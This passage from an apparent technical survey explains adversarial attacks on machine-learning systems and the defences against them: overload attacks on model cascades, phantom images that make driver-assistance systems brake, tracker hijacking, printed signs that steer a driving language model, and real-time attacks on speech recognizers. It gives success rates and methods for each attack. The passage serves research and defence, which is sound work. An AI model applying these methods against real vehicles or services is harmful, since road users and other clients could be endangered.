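These figures also leave out the effect of waiting cars on the cars behind them. A car stopped in a junction makes it harder for those cars to navigate, and they may send requests for help too. If every ten waiting cars caused one extra request a minute, the backlog would pass 600 after 14 minutes instead of 30.

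Where the car waits matters as much as how long it waits. Smith has argued for years that a safe stop should meet a minimum standard. He thinks a car that merely pauses in a lane of moving traffic, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in the lower class of automation that still depends on a person to take over.

### Overloading the human or the server on purpose

Someone who wanted to stop a fleet could try to cause the same overload, which would be a latency attack. In the hypothetical control room, 20 additional requests a minute would use up the spare capacity, and any more would start a backlog. The attacker could cause this by making enough cars request confirmation at once, for example by cutting power to traffic signals, without access to the cars' software or to the operators.

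Nobody is known to have caused the San Francisco backlog deliberately, but *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack of this kind on a pair of image classifiers. A small model on a local device answers in 1.3 ms when it is confident, meaning that the probabilities of its two most likely classes differ by at least 0.72. Otherwise, the device sends the image to a larger model on a shared server, which takes 27.4 ms. Without an attack, the device sends about 46% of images to the server, and the pair classifies 89.8% of all images correctly, compared with 90.8% for the large model alone and 74.3% for the small one.

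The attack alters an image just enough to narrow that gap. With full access to the small model, Gu and colleagues raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9% by changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and a limit of one level was enough. An attacker who could see only whether an image went to the server reached 88.5% by trying up to 30 random alterations on each image. A universal perturbation, computed in advance, reached 78.8%. An attacker who can choose the images can send unaltered ones that are hard for the small model.

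The effect on other users depends on the queue. The server can process 36.5 images a second. Out of a total of 50 requests a second, it normally receives 23 and is busy 63% of the time. If half of the 50 requests come from attackers, the server receives 25 a second from them and 11.5 from ordinary users, which together equal its capacity. The slowest 1% of ordinary users' server requests then took at least 1,738 ms, compared with at least 165 ms before. This is close to the longest possible delay, because the queue holds 64 requests at 27.4 ms each and the server rejects any that do not fit.

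The tenfold increase applies to a server that was already fairly busy. The same attack multiplied the delay by 2.7 at 40 requests a second and by 1.6 at 30. Gu and colleagues measured the processing times on real hardware but simulated the queue, with a single server and no network delay. Adding servers when demand rises would presumably reduce the delay but increase the provider's costs.

Gu and colleagues tried cleaning the images with twelve settings of methods such as compression and blurring, but an attacker who adapted to them still pushed at least 99.8% of images to the server. Their defence, Bounded Escalation, therefore limits how often each client may use the server instead of trying to recognize altered images. It also keeps anonymous clients out of half of the queue and serves clients who have proved their identity first. An optional global limit applies to all anonymous clients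 combined. This is an admission cap, which restricts how much work may enter a computationally demanding stage, and designers can put similar caps inside a car's perception software.

The attackers in the main test posed as 250 separate clients. Each requested the server once every ten seconds on average, far below the per-client limit.

| Defence in Gu and colleagues' test | Slowest 1% of ordinary server requests take at least | Same, identified clients only | Legitimate anonymous server requests refused |
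|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global limit | 1,600 ms | 77 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the global limit | 85 ms | 72 ms | 52.1% |

Without the global limit, identified clients were protected, but anonymous clients waited almost as long as before. The global limit solved this but refused about half of the legitimate anonymous requests. It admits about 15 anonymous requests a second, while attackers send 25 and legitimate anonymous clients send 6. The limit does not distinguish between them, so it admits roughly 48% of each. Raising it to 32 requests a second cut the refusals to 3%, but the delay rose again to about 1.5 s.

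A refused client still gets the answer the small model has already produced, but that answer is less likely to be right. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for all ordinary users falls from 89.7% to 85.5%. They describe the full defence as suitable only where anonymous users can accept service without guarantees.

Other kinds of model share this weakness with image classifiers. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes altered pictures that make a weak language-and-image model pass more of its work to a stronger one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) considers text models arranged in the same way and compares large numbers of forced fallbacks to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker exhausts a shared resource so that others cannot use it.

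Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that whether extra work becomes a failure depends partly on what the system does with a late result. A control room could cap requests, as the server does, and promptly answer those it accepted. But a car whose request is refused needs a second fallback, either crossing without confirmation or pulling over, and it may be unable to do either in the middle of a jammed junction.

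### Waymo's changes and the later stoppages

After the blackout, Waymo began sending all its cars an update with information about regional outages, so that they would request fewer confirmations and cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. At the March hearing, Waymo also described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for its hotline staff. The update should shorten the queue in another blackout, but it also removes some human checks, and Waymo's post contains no figures on how many of those checks were useful.

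California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) looked into the incident and said it was preparing rules for remote drivers. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo, which replied on 30 January 2026. After another mass stoppage in July, the mayor called for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

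The July stoppage had a different immediate cause. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio as crowds left the Fourth of July fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some of them ran out of battery in the jam and then made it worse. In a letter quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), the mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Waymo attributed the disruption to congestion. An update about power outages would not have helped with the congestion or the dead batteries.

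On 18 November 2026, cars stopped again, this time on flooded streets during heavy rain, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, having already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and had tightened its weather restrictions in response. Some of the November stoppages may therefore have resulted from the tighter restrictions, but at least one car was disabled, and the reports don't establish why each of the others stopped.

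That month, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), not because of the stoppages in the city.

All three stoppages hit many cars at once, but Waymo blamed a backlog of confirmation requests only for the blackout. When more storms were due on 23 November, Waymo talked to the city beforehand and suspended its Bay Area service at 4 am, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This kept its cars out of the floods but left its customers without a ride. Waymo could prepare because forecasters had predicted the storms, whereas the substation fire came without warning.

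## Brief false objects shown to driver-assistance systems

Nobody tampered with the cars in Tempe or San Francisco, but an attacker can make a car brake for no reason without touching it, by showing its camera a picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tried this on two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which warn the driver of hazards or take over some of the braking and steering. They use the word "phantom" for a picture of a person, car or sign that has no depth but that the system treats as real. An attacker can project a phantom onto the road or insert it into the video on a hacked roadside screen.

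### The 2020 experiments

The two systems were the Tesla Model X, in two hardware versions (HW 2.5 and the newer HW 3), and the Mobileye 630 Pro, a camera unit that notifies the driver but does not control the car. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, describe the Mobileye as the most popular off-the-shelf system of its time.

On a closed road, the team projected a pedestrian onto the ground ahead of the older Tesla, which was on cruise control at 18 mph (8 m/s). The car braked to 14 mph (6.3 m/s). For the newer Tesla, they stood a 42-inch television in the road in place of a billboard and played an advertisement with a stop sign in one corner for half a second. The car, which was on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye unit gave the driver a false speed limit after the team projected a road sign. An earlier version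 of *Phantom of the ADAS* also reports a car steering towards the oncoming lane.

To find out how long a phantom has to last, the team placed a white screen 2 m in front of a Tesla and projected stop signs for anything from one frame of a 24-frame-per-second video (about 41 ms) to a full second. The car recognized every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms, or ten frames. The test showed short signs more often than long ones, 24 times for a single frame and once for the full second. If the team played each video once, the perfect score above ten frames rests on 105 showings. The Mobileye unit needed only an eighth of a second, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*. (The project page of Nassi and colleagues gives 125 ms for the stop sign that halted the Tesla, but their detailed description of that test gives 500 ms, so the shorter figure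 probably belongs to the Mobileye.)

At 30 frames a second, an eighth of a second is about four frames, as many as Wald's test needed in the earlier example. At the same rate, 416 ms is between 12 and 13 frames. Because these measurements were made from outside the systems, they don't show whether the Tesla applied a persistence filter or was slower to detect the sign.

The older Tesla also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing where the pedestrian appeared to be. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for whatever the camera detects, even if no other sensor confirms it. They told both companies about their findings.

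### Tests of newer systems

These results describe cars from 2020, so we can't infer from them how a current Tesla would react. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving in ten cases on a track, at 8.9 m/s. In some, another vehicle turned left across its path, and in others a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk. The car passed all ten, but a car that brakes for every picture of a pedestrian would also pass, so this result covers only one side of the trade-off between braking for hazards and ignoring false objects.

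*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contains the closest recent counterpart to the phantom tests. A projector put false lane lines on a track in front of self-driving test platforms and stayed on for the whole eight-second attack window, much longer than any persistence filter could reasonably wait.

*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they take on their intended shape only from a particular viewpoint. In simulations at 20 to 50 mph, the attack reached its full effect only 6 to 8 m from the image. A car at 50 mph (22 m/s) covers 8 m in 0.36 s, so its motion makes even a static image a brief false object. At that distance, the car is also too close to stop or to collect much more evidence.

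Some newer driving models can also read text, which attackers can exploit. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that attacks using signs with misleading instructions succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a driving model that processes images and language. In one case, the model chose to turn left although it had recognized pedestrians crossing there. The researchers used simulations and a miniature car. Ismail (2026) cautions in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that the attack does not necessarily endanger existing vehicles yet. Because such a sign is a real object that stays in view, checking how long it appears would not stop the attack.

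### Why a longer filter does not solve the problem

A persistence filter, which ignores objects that appear too briefly, is the obvious remedy for a half-second stop sign, but it also delays the response to real hazards. In the running example, the car has 17 frames (0.57 s) before it must brake for a pedestrian who comes into view 40 m ahead. A half-second filter uses 15 of those frames, during which the car travels 10 m, and leaves two for detection and all other processing. Uber's one-second action suppression would have lasted longer than the stop sign in the advertisement, but also longer than the time the car has before it must brake.

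The attacker can easily show the picture for longer. Any filter that lets the car brake in time for the real pedestrian must decide within 0.57 s, so a convincing picture that lasts 0.57 s will pass it too. Changing how long the filter waits cannot separate the two cases, because they look the same to the camera during that time.

A slower car has more time to decide whether to brake. At 8.9 m/s it can stop in 5.7 m, which leaves 3.8 s if a pedestrian is 40 m away. A filter that adjusts to distance could therefore ignore a phantom at 40 m unless it lasts for several seconds. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the car has only 0.48 s even at this speed, so the attacker can project the picture at 10 m instead.

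A filter does make the attack easier to notice. A driver can easily miss a stop sign that appears in the corner of an advertisement for half a second, but probably not a glowing figure that stands on the road for three seconds. This helps less in a driverless taxi, where nobody has to watch the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a less noticeable attack, which hides a road sign in a printed poster that can hang for weeks, so that a driver-assistance system detects the sign but people do not.

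A system can also check for objects that appear or disappear abruptly, as phantoms do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, includes a monitor that flags objects that flicker, since a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing from frame to frame. But a phantom that appears only once looks suspicious only when it vanishes, and the car may have reacted by then. The Tesla in the advertisement test needed less than half a second to recognize the sign.

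### How a tracker absorbs errors and how an attacker can use it

The tracker between the detector and the brakes already works as a persistence filter. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined a common design that starts a track only after the detector has found the object in six consecutive frames and deletes it only after 60 frames without a matching box. At 30 frames a second, these limits are 0.2 s and 2 s. A false box that lasts a frame or two never becomes a track. If the detector misses a real pedestrian for half a second, the tracker keeps her track and predicts her position from her last estimated velocity.

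To erase a real object by fooling only the detector, an attacker has to suppress it in 60 frames in a row, because a single detection renews the track. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack must succeed in more than 98% of frames (59 out of 60 is 98.3%), and they knew of no attack that came close. In the best road test they cite, the attack succeeded in about 70% of frames.

If the frames were independent, even a 98.3% success rate per frame would usually fail, because the chance of 60 successes in a row would be only 36%. At 90% per frame, that chance would be 0.2%. In practice, the frames are not independent, so long runs are more likely than these figures suggest.

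Jia and colleagues needed far fewer frames for an attack they call tracker hijacking, which targets the tracker's estimate of motion. Ignoring the camera's own movement, suppose a parked car has a box 100 pixels wide. For one frame, the attack suppresses this box and creates another of the same size, 30 pixels closer to the middle of the road. The area the two boxes share is 54% of the area they cover together, so the tracker assigns the false box to the parked car's track and infers that the car has started to move.

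If the tracker gives the new box full weight, it predicts that the car will move another 30 pixels by the next frame. By then the attack is over and the detector reports the true box again, but this box overlaps the prediction by only 25%. A tracker that requires 30% overlap will treat it as a new object. The old track, which no longer matches any object, continues into the road.

Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which gives each new box only partial weight, so the attack usually takes two or three frames. The false track can then survive for the full two seconds, during which the parked car seems to be cutting in. An attacker can also push the track of a car ahead out of the lane. The system then does not track the real car until the detector has found it in six more frames. The six-frame requirement does not prevent the hijacking, because the attacker takes over a track that has already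 met it.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips they selected from a random sample of 100. Hijacking succeeded nearly every time with three attacked frames, while an attack on the detector alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single attacked frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on a setting of the Kalman filter.

All of these tests used recorded video, and Jia and colleagues left physical tests to future work. The attack computed each alteration from the frame, with access to the detector and to the tracker's current state. Someone at the roadside has neither that access nor the time to compute each alteration.

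Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, have since attacked trackers physically, though on drones that follow a person instead of on cars. Such a drone holds its distance by keeping the person's box the same size. A pattern on an umbrella makes the tracker report a smaller box, so the drone flies closer, and the pattern keeps working as it approaches. With full knowledge of the tracking model, they succeeded in every trial in pulling their own drone close enough to capture or crash. They also captured or crashed commercial drones made by DJI and HoverAir without that knowledge. The umbrella carries one fixed pattern, so a physical attack on a tracker does not require a new computation for every frame. (An attacker can also slow a tracker down by flooding it with false boxes.)

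### Checking appearance and motion

Nassi and colleagues' own defence uses four small neural networks to detect physical differences between phantoms and real road signs. One checks whether a sign makes sense in its surroundings, one checks the surface for traces of brick or leaves, and one detects unusual brightness. The fourth estimates depth from how parts of the image shift between frames as the car moves. A fifth network combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or phantom.

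This detector caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs, while a single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. The detector took 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics card, in which time the car in the example would travel less than 3 cm. The depth network also needs a second frame. Across seven sign detectors, the defence cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to below 1% on average.

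The absence of false alarms gives limited reassurance. A false alarm here means ignoring a real stop sign, and the team set the threshold so that none would occur. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a system that ignores one real sign in 1,700 could still have made no errors. The test and training images also came from the same collections, which contained night drives and projections onto nine surfaces. The results therefore provide little evidence about daytime billboards and none about projected pedestrians.

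The team also tried eight adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the networks. The combined detector was more accurate than the individual networks by over 50% on average. An attacker who fools one check may still fail another. For example, a smooth wall hides the distortions in a projected sign, but it is an odd place for a sign. Depth is hard to fake by projection because all parts of a flat picture shift together, though it is a weaker clue for road signs, which are also flat. Other methods of estimating depth have their own weaknesses. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

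*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits the class the detector assigned to it. It is designed for attacks that change an object's class, such as a screen on the back of a truck that makes the car behind detect a person. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the class using only the positions and shapes of the boxes the detector draws around the object. If this prediction differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

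PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of simulated attacks by attackers who did not know about it. Adaptive attackers also tried to give the boxes a plausible shape and movement, and the detection rate fell to 98.7% for small altered areas and 85.7% for the largest patches. When the attacker could alter more than half of the picture, the rate was 42%. On the road, with a television or a projector altering the appearance of a vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two pictures of people, both while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

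PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered objects in real driving video. With ten objects in view, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% if the errors were independent. A car could therefore hardly rely on an alarm alone to decide whether to brake.

The delay may also be longer than the reported 0.17 s. PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 s at 30 frames a second. But their test video had only five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, five frames contain much less movement, and the accuracy might be lower. If PercepGuard needs most of a second, its answer would arrive after the car in the example must brake.

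Other researchers have found lower detection rates. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) measured an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score) of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences, although the paper also promotes a competing defence that scored slightly higher. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted boxes only slightly and left the class unchanged, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella pattern to keep the boxes consistent over time, and report that it can bypass current consistency-based defences. In *VOGUES* (2024), Muller, Man and colleagues describe a later check from PercepGuard's developers that forced adaptive attackers to use alterations 30 times stronger than earlier tracking attacks had needed.

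The 2020 phantoms would probably also pass a motion check. As the car approaches, a picture of a pedestrian on the road grows and shifts in the image much as a person standing there would, so its motion is consistent with its classification as a pedestrian.

### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can supply information missing from the picture. Man and colleagues gave PercepGuard the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, then tested it in simulation against adaptive attackers who controlled different sensors. The false-alarm rate in that simulation was about 8%, roughly the same as without the speed data.

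| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and laser scanner | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

The car's own speed mattered most. An object that stays directly ahead of a car moving at 40 mph is not a pedestrian, whatever its shape. The relative speed from the laser scanner added less, because the system can already estimate it from how fast the box grows. An attacker has to get within a few centimeters of the car to falsify the speed sensor's readings, so the last two rows describe difficult attacks.

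Attackers can also create false objects in laser-scanner data. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares each detected object's position with the one predicted from its earlier motion. It reports a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for false cars, and a speed of 41 scans a second, or about 24 ms per scan.

The simplest rule would be to brake only when the camera and another sensor agree. This would prevent the car from braking for a projected pedestrian, but the system would also miss every real pedestrian that either sensor missed. If the camera finds 99% of pedestrians in time and the radar finds 90%, and their misses are unrelated, the car will brake for only about 89%.

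Alternatively, the system could count a missing radar return as evidence against the object, as in Wald's test. If the radar also gives a false return 10% of the time when nobody is there, a missing return lowers the total by 2.20, slightly more than one camera hit adds. If the system counts it once, the car needs five hits instead of four, so the attacker only has to show the picture for one more frame. If the system counts it in every frame, the total never reaches the threshold, either for the phantom or for a real pedestrian whom the radar keeps missing.

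## Attacks on speech and sensor streams made while the input is still arriving

An attacker who wants a voice assistant to mishear a command can prepare less in advance than one who projects a picture of a pedestrian onto a road. The picture can be ready days ahead, but the command does not exist until the user speaks it.

In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker who, at time t, has observed the input up to t but can alter it only from time t + d + 1 onwards, where d is the delay from computing and playing the alteration. At the start of a word, the attacker can alter nearly all of it but knows nothing about it. As the word continues, the attacker learns more but has less left to alter, and by the end can alter nothing.

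The attack is possible because speech is partly predictable. The sounds at the start of a word limit how it can continue, so the attacker can look for an alteration that is likely to work on the remaining possibilities.

### An attacker trained to imitate an offline attack

Gong and colleagues attacked a small neural network that recognizes ten spoken commands, such as "stop", "left" and "yes", in one-second recordings. The network classified 88.7% of validation recordings correctly. The attacker could query it without limit and see the confidence scores for its answers, but did not know its internal workings. The attack counted as a success if the network gave any wrong answer.

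The attack adds five bursts of noise, each 0.01 s long, so it alters only 5% of the recording. Gong and colleagues chose short, loud bursts because very quiet noise would pose little threat when played through the air. They also fixed the loudness within each burst, so the attacker only has to decide when to play the five bursts.

Gong and colleagues first ran an offline attack that searched the complete recording for the five best times for its bursts. It kept ten candidate sets of times, combined them into new ones, and retained those that most reduced the network's confidence in the right word. The search ran for 75 rounds and queried the network hundreds of times for a single recording. They produced over 20,000 examples this way and trained a second network to predict the same five times from only the part of the recording heard so far. They preferred imitation to trial and error because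 an attacker learns whether an attack has worked only at the end of the word, which reveals little about which burst was badly timed.

During an attack, the second network updates its predicted times for the five bursts every 0.01 s and plays each burst as soon as its predicted time has come or passed. Its initial predictions are much the same for every recording and change sharply once the speech begins. In one recording that Gong and colleagues trace, the predictions settled only halfway through the speech, after three of the five bursts had already played.

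The live attack succeeded on up to 43.5% of recordings, clearly more than random noise did but about half the 90.5% achieved by the best offline attack. Its success rate was nearly as high, up to 42.2%, on recordings that the target network had not seen in training. For most noise levels, the live attack's success rate was 30% to 50% of the offline attack's.

The missing half of the word seems to explain little of the gap. The live bursts were on average 0.1135 s away from the moments the offline attack chose, and the second network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 s when it received the entire recording. Gong and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from imperfect imitation, partly because repeating the offline search gives different answers, so there is no single correct answer to learn. Better training might therefore raise the success rate considerably.

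However, they added the noise to the recordings digitally and did not model how sound weakens and distorts on its way to a microphone. The bursts are also audible, although they sound like ordinary loudspeaker buzz.

### Choosing which items to attack

In a longer stream, the attacker also has to decide which items to attack. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker who sits between a sensor and the system that uses its data. Unlike someone with a loudspeaker, this attacker sees each item in full and can alter it before passing it on. But every altered item adds to the risk of detection, so the attacker may alter only k of the n items, and must decide whether to alter each one before the next arrives.

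This is the k-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n candidates in random order, has to hire or reject each on the spot, and wants the best k. The value of an item here is the target model's loss on the altered version, which measures how wrong its answer would be. Mladenovic and colleagues propose a rule called Virtual+:

1. Let the first t items pass and keep a list of the k highest values among them.
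2. Compare each later item with the lowest value on the list. If the new value is at least as high, attack the item and put its value on the list in place of the lowest one.
3. Stop after k attacks.

With two attacks (k = 2) and a long stream, the attacker should let the first 38.24% of the items pass, or about four in ten. Suppose the values arrive in the order 31, 58, 12, 44, 27, 52, 95, 20, 73, 66. The attacker lets the first four pass and lists the two highest, 58 and 44. The fifth value, 27, is too low to attack. The sixth, 52, is higher than 44, so the attacker attacks it and replaces 44 with 52 on the list. The seventh, 95, is higher than 52, so the attacker uses the second attack on it. The remaining items pass untouched. The attacked values total 147, which is 88% of the highest possible total, 168 (95 + 73).

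An older rule, Virtual, would have skipped the 95 because the value it had to beat came from an item the attacker had already chosen. It would have taken the 73 instead, for a total of 125.

The result depends heavily on the order in which the items arrive. In 13% of orders, the 95 and the 73 are both among the first four items, so no later item can beat the list and the attacker never attacks.

The competitive ratio is a rule's average total over all orders divided by the best possible total, for the least favorable set of values. For long streams, Mladenovic and colleagues prove a ratio of at least 0.427 for k = 2, 0.457 for k = 3 and 0.477 for k = 4. For k = 1, the best possible ratio is 1/e, or about 0.368. Up to k = 4, no other known rule with a single waiting period has a better guarantee.

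In the worst case, everything except the best k items is worthless, so the ratio is the average chance of catching each of the best k. With ten items and a wait of four, that chance is 47.5%, compared with 20% for choosing two items at random. For the ten values in the example, averaged over all orders, Virtual+ would collect 64% of the best total and random choice 57%. The difference is small because the values are fairly evenly spread. Virtual+ gains more when a few items are worth far more than the rest.

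An attacker usually can't run the target model, so they have to estimate each item's value with a similar model. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that each of the k items with the highest true values has a probability of at least γ of also being among the k items with the highest estimates. The competitive ratio is then at least γ times its original value. With γ = 0.7 and k = 2, the ratio is at least 0.30.

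They tested the rule on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The attacker received the images in random order, never queried the target, and altered the images with one of two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that increases the model's error, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and is usually stronger. The table gives the share of 1,000 chosen images that the target misclassified.

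| Images and method | Random choice | Virtual+ | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST, PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

With good selection, the weaker method overtook the stronger one. Virtual+ came close to the best choice even when its estimates were poor. On MNIST with FGSM, it selected only 27% of the thousand most valuable images, but the attacker can use any image that the target will get wrong.

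In the second row, random choice did better than the best choice in hindsight. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that many PGD alterations that look very strong on the attacker's model fail on the target. That could explain the low figure for Virtual+, but not the hindsight result, which uses the target's own values, so this row is hard to interpret.

Choosing which images to attack also worked against models trained on altered images to make them resistant. On CIFAR-10, with 100 FGSM attacks, attacks on randomly chosen images fooled the resistant model 32.6% of the time, while attacks on images chosen by Virtual+ fooled it 96.5% of the time. Against ordinary models, the Virtual+ rate was lower, at 86.3%. A resistant model fails on fewer images, but the attacker's estimates identify those images more reliably. A model's average accuracy under attack can therefore be a poor predictor of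 its performance against an attacker who chooses when to attack.

These streams were shuffled photographs, though, and the guarantee depends on items arriving in random order. In video, frames that are easy to attack come in clusters, and the first 38% of a drive may not resemble the rest. Scattered successes may also achieve little against a persistence filter or Wald's test. The attacker also has to compute an alteration for every item, including the many it lets pass, just to estimate the item's value.

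### Saving time

That computation is slow. In one test on speech, PGD took over three seconds to alter two seconds of sound. An attacker can avoid most of this delay by preparing the alteration in advance, refining a prepared starting point live, or predicting what will work on the sound to come.

A universal perturbation requires no computation during the attack. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli and Koerich (2019) tested such perturbations on sound classifiers. Those built to cause a chosen wrong answer succeeded more than 85.0% of the time, and those built to cause any wrong answer succeeded more than 83.1% of the time. But the sound still has to arrive at the right moment. If it is designed to coincide with the start of a word and plays a tenth of a second late, it overlaps a different part of the word.

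Several methods make an attack depend less on exactly when the added sound starts. AdvPulse accounts for varying start times when computing its universal perturbation, according to a summary in *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022). *PhantomSound* (2023) allows for the attacker's reaction time by minimizing the average loss over several start positions, though testing five positions takes five times as many queries to the target. It also uses single speech sounds of 50 to 300 ms, which can fit within one word, lasting roughly 281 to 387 ms. *AudioFool* (2023) uses sounds whose mix of frequencies stays constant over time, so a shift in timing makes little difference.

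*GhostPrefix* (2026) places a universal sound before the speech instead of on top of it, so the sound does not have to be aligned with the speech. The attacker can try to force a chosen transcript or just cause errors, and the method applies to several kinds of recognizer, including those that incorporate a language model. In the terms of Gong and colleagues, this attacker acts before observing anything, and so cannot adapt to what the user says.

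ROOM computes part of an attack on an image classifier before the image arrives. Guesmi and colleagues first compute alterations that cause sample images of one class to be classified as another, and keep the alteration that correlates most strongly with the rest. When a new image of the first class arrives, PGD starts from this alteration instead of from zero. On CIFAR-10, they report a 60% success rate at 200 images a second, compared with 1.4 images a second for ordinary PGD at the same success rate.

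Other results in the same paper suggest a much smaller gain. Ordinary PGD fooled the model on 59% of CIFAR-10 images after two steps, while ROOM fooled it on 51% after one step and 73% after two, so the prepared start saved about one step. In a separate comparison, ordinary PGD fooled the model on 70% of images at 12 images a second. Guesmi and colleagues report an average speed-up of 12-fold for PGD, whereas the first pair of figures implies 140-fold.

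For larger photographs, ROOM reached 60% at 16 images a second, or one every 62 ms, nearly two frames of the 30-frame-per-second camera in the running example. Like the attacker in Mladenovic and colleagues' work, ROOM has to intercept the image before the system processes it. It also needs full access to the model.

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) describes a device that plays a quiet sound to protect speakers from having their conversation transcribed through nearby microphones. A neural network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of sound to play half a second later. The speech could continue in too many ways to predict, so the network learns to produce a single sound that disrupts most of the likely continuations. The calculation takes only 14 ms, which leaves the rest of the delay for recording and playback.

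The table shows the effect on DeepSpeech, the recognizer for which the network was trained. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. All the added sounds had the same loudness limit.

| Sound added to the speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise | 12.8% |
| PGD, computed on earlier speech | 20.5% |
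| Predicted sound | 80.2% |
| PGD, computed on the complete recording | 100.9% |

The 20.5% figure favors PGD, because Chiquier and colleagues applied its alteration to the later speech without counting the seconds PGD needed to run. An alteration fitted to past speech is therefore nearly useless half a second later, even if computing it takes no time. The predicted sound raised errors about three quarters as much as PGD did with the complete recording. That share is larger than the half Gong and colleagues reached, but Chiquier and colleagues had full access to the recognizer and played sound continuously instead of in five bursts.

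When Chiquier and colleagues played each speaker a sound computed for someone else, the speech recognizer's error rate fell to 35.0%. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the person has just said, and a fixed sound would lose that part. Short, common words were the hardest to disrupt. People who transcribed the altered speech made only 4% more errors than with the original.

Defences lowered the error rate, but not enough to make the transcripts readable again. Noise removal brought it down to 47.0%. Training the recognizer on altered speech brought it down to 52.5%, but raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 11.3% to 18.7%. Chiquier and colleagues measured both defences after retraining their network against them, as an adaptive attacker would.

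The protection was weaker against Wav2Vec2, a recognizer it had not been trained against. Wav2Vec2 made errors on 28.0% of words, up from 3.8%, so an eavesdropper would still have got most of the conversation. Tests in real rooms gave encouraging examples but no error rates. *VSMask* (2023) uses the same predictive approach to protect live speech from programs that clone voices.

### A guarantee for models with a short memory

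The defences above worked to some extent against the attacks that researchers tried, but a stronger attack might defeat them. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) instead proves a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. The proof covers models that base each output on only the last w items of the stream.

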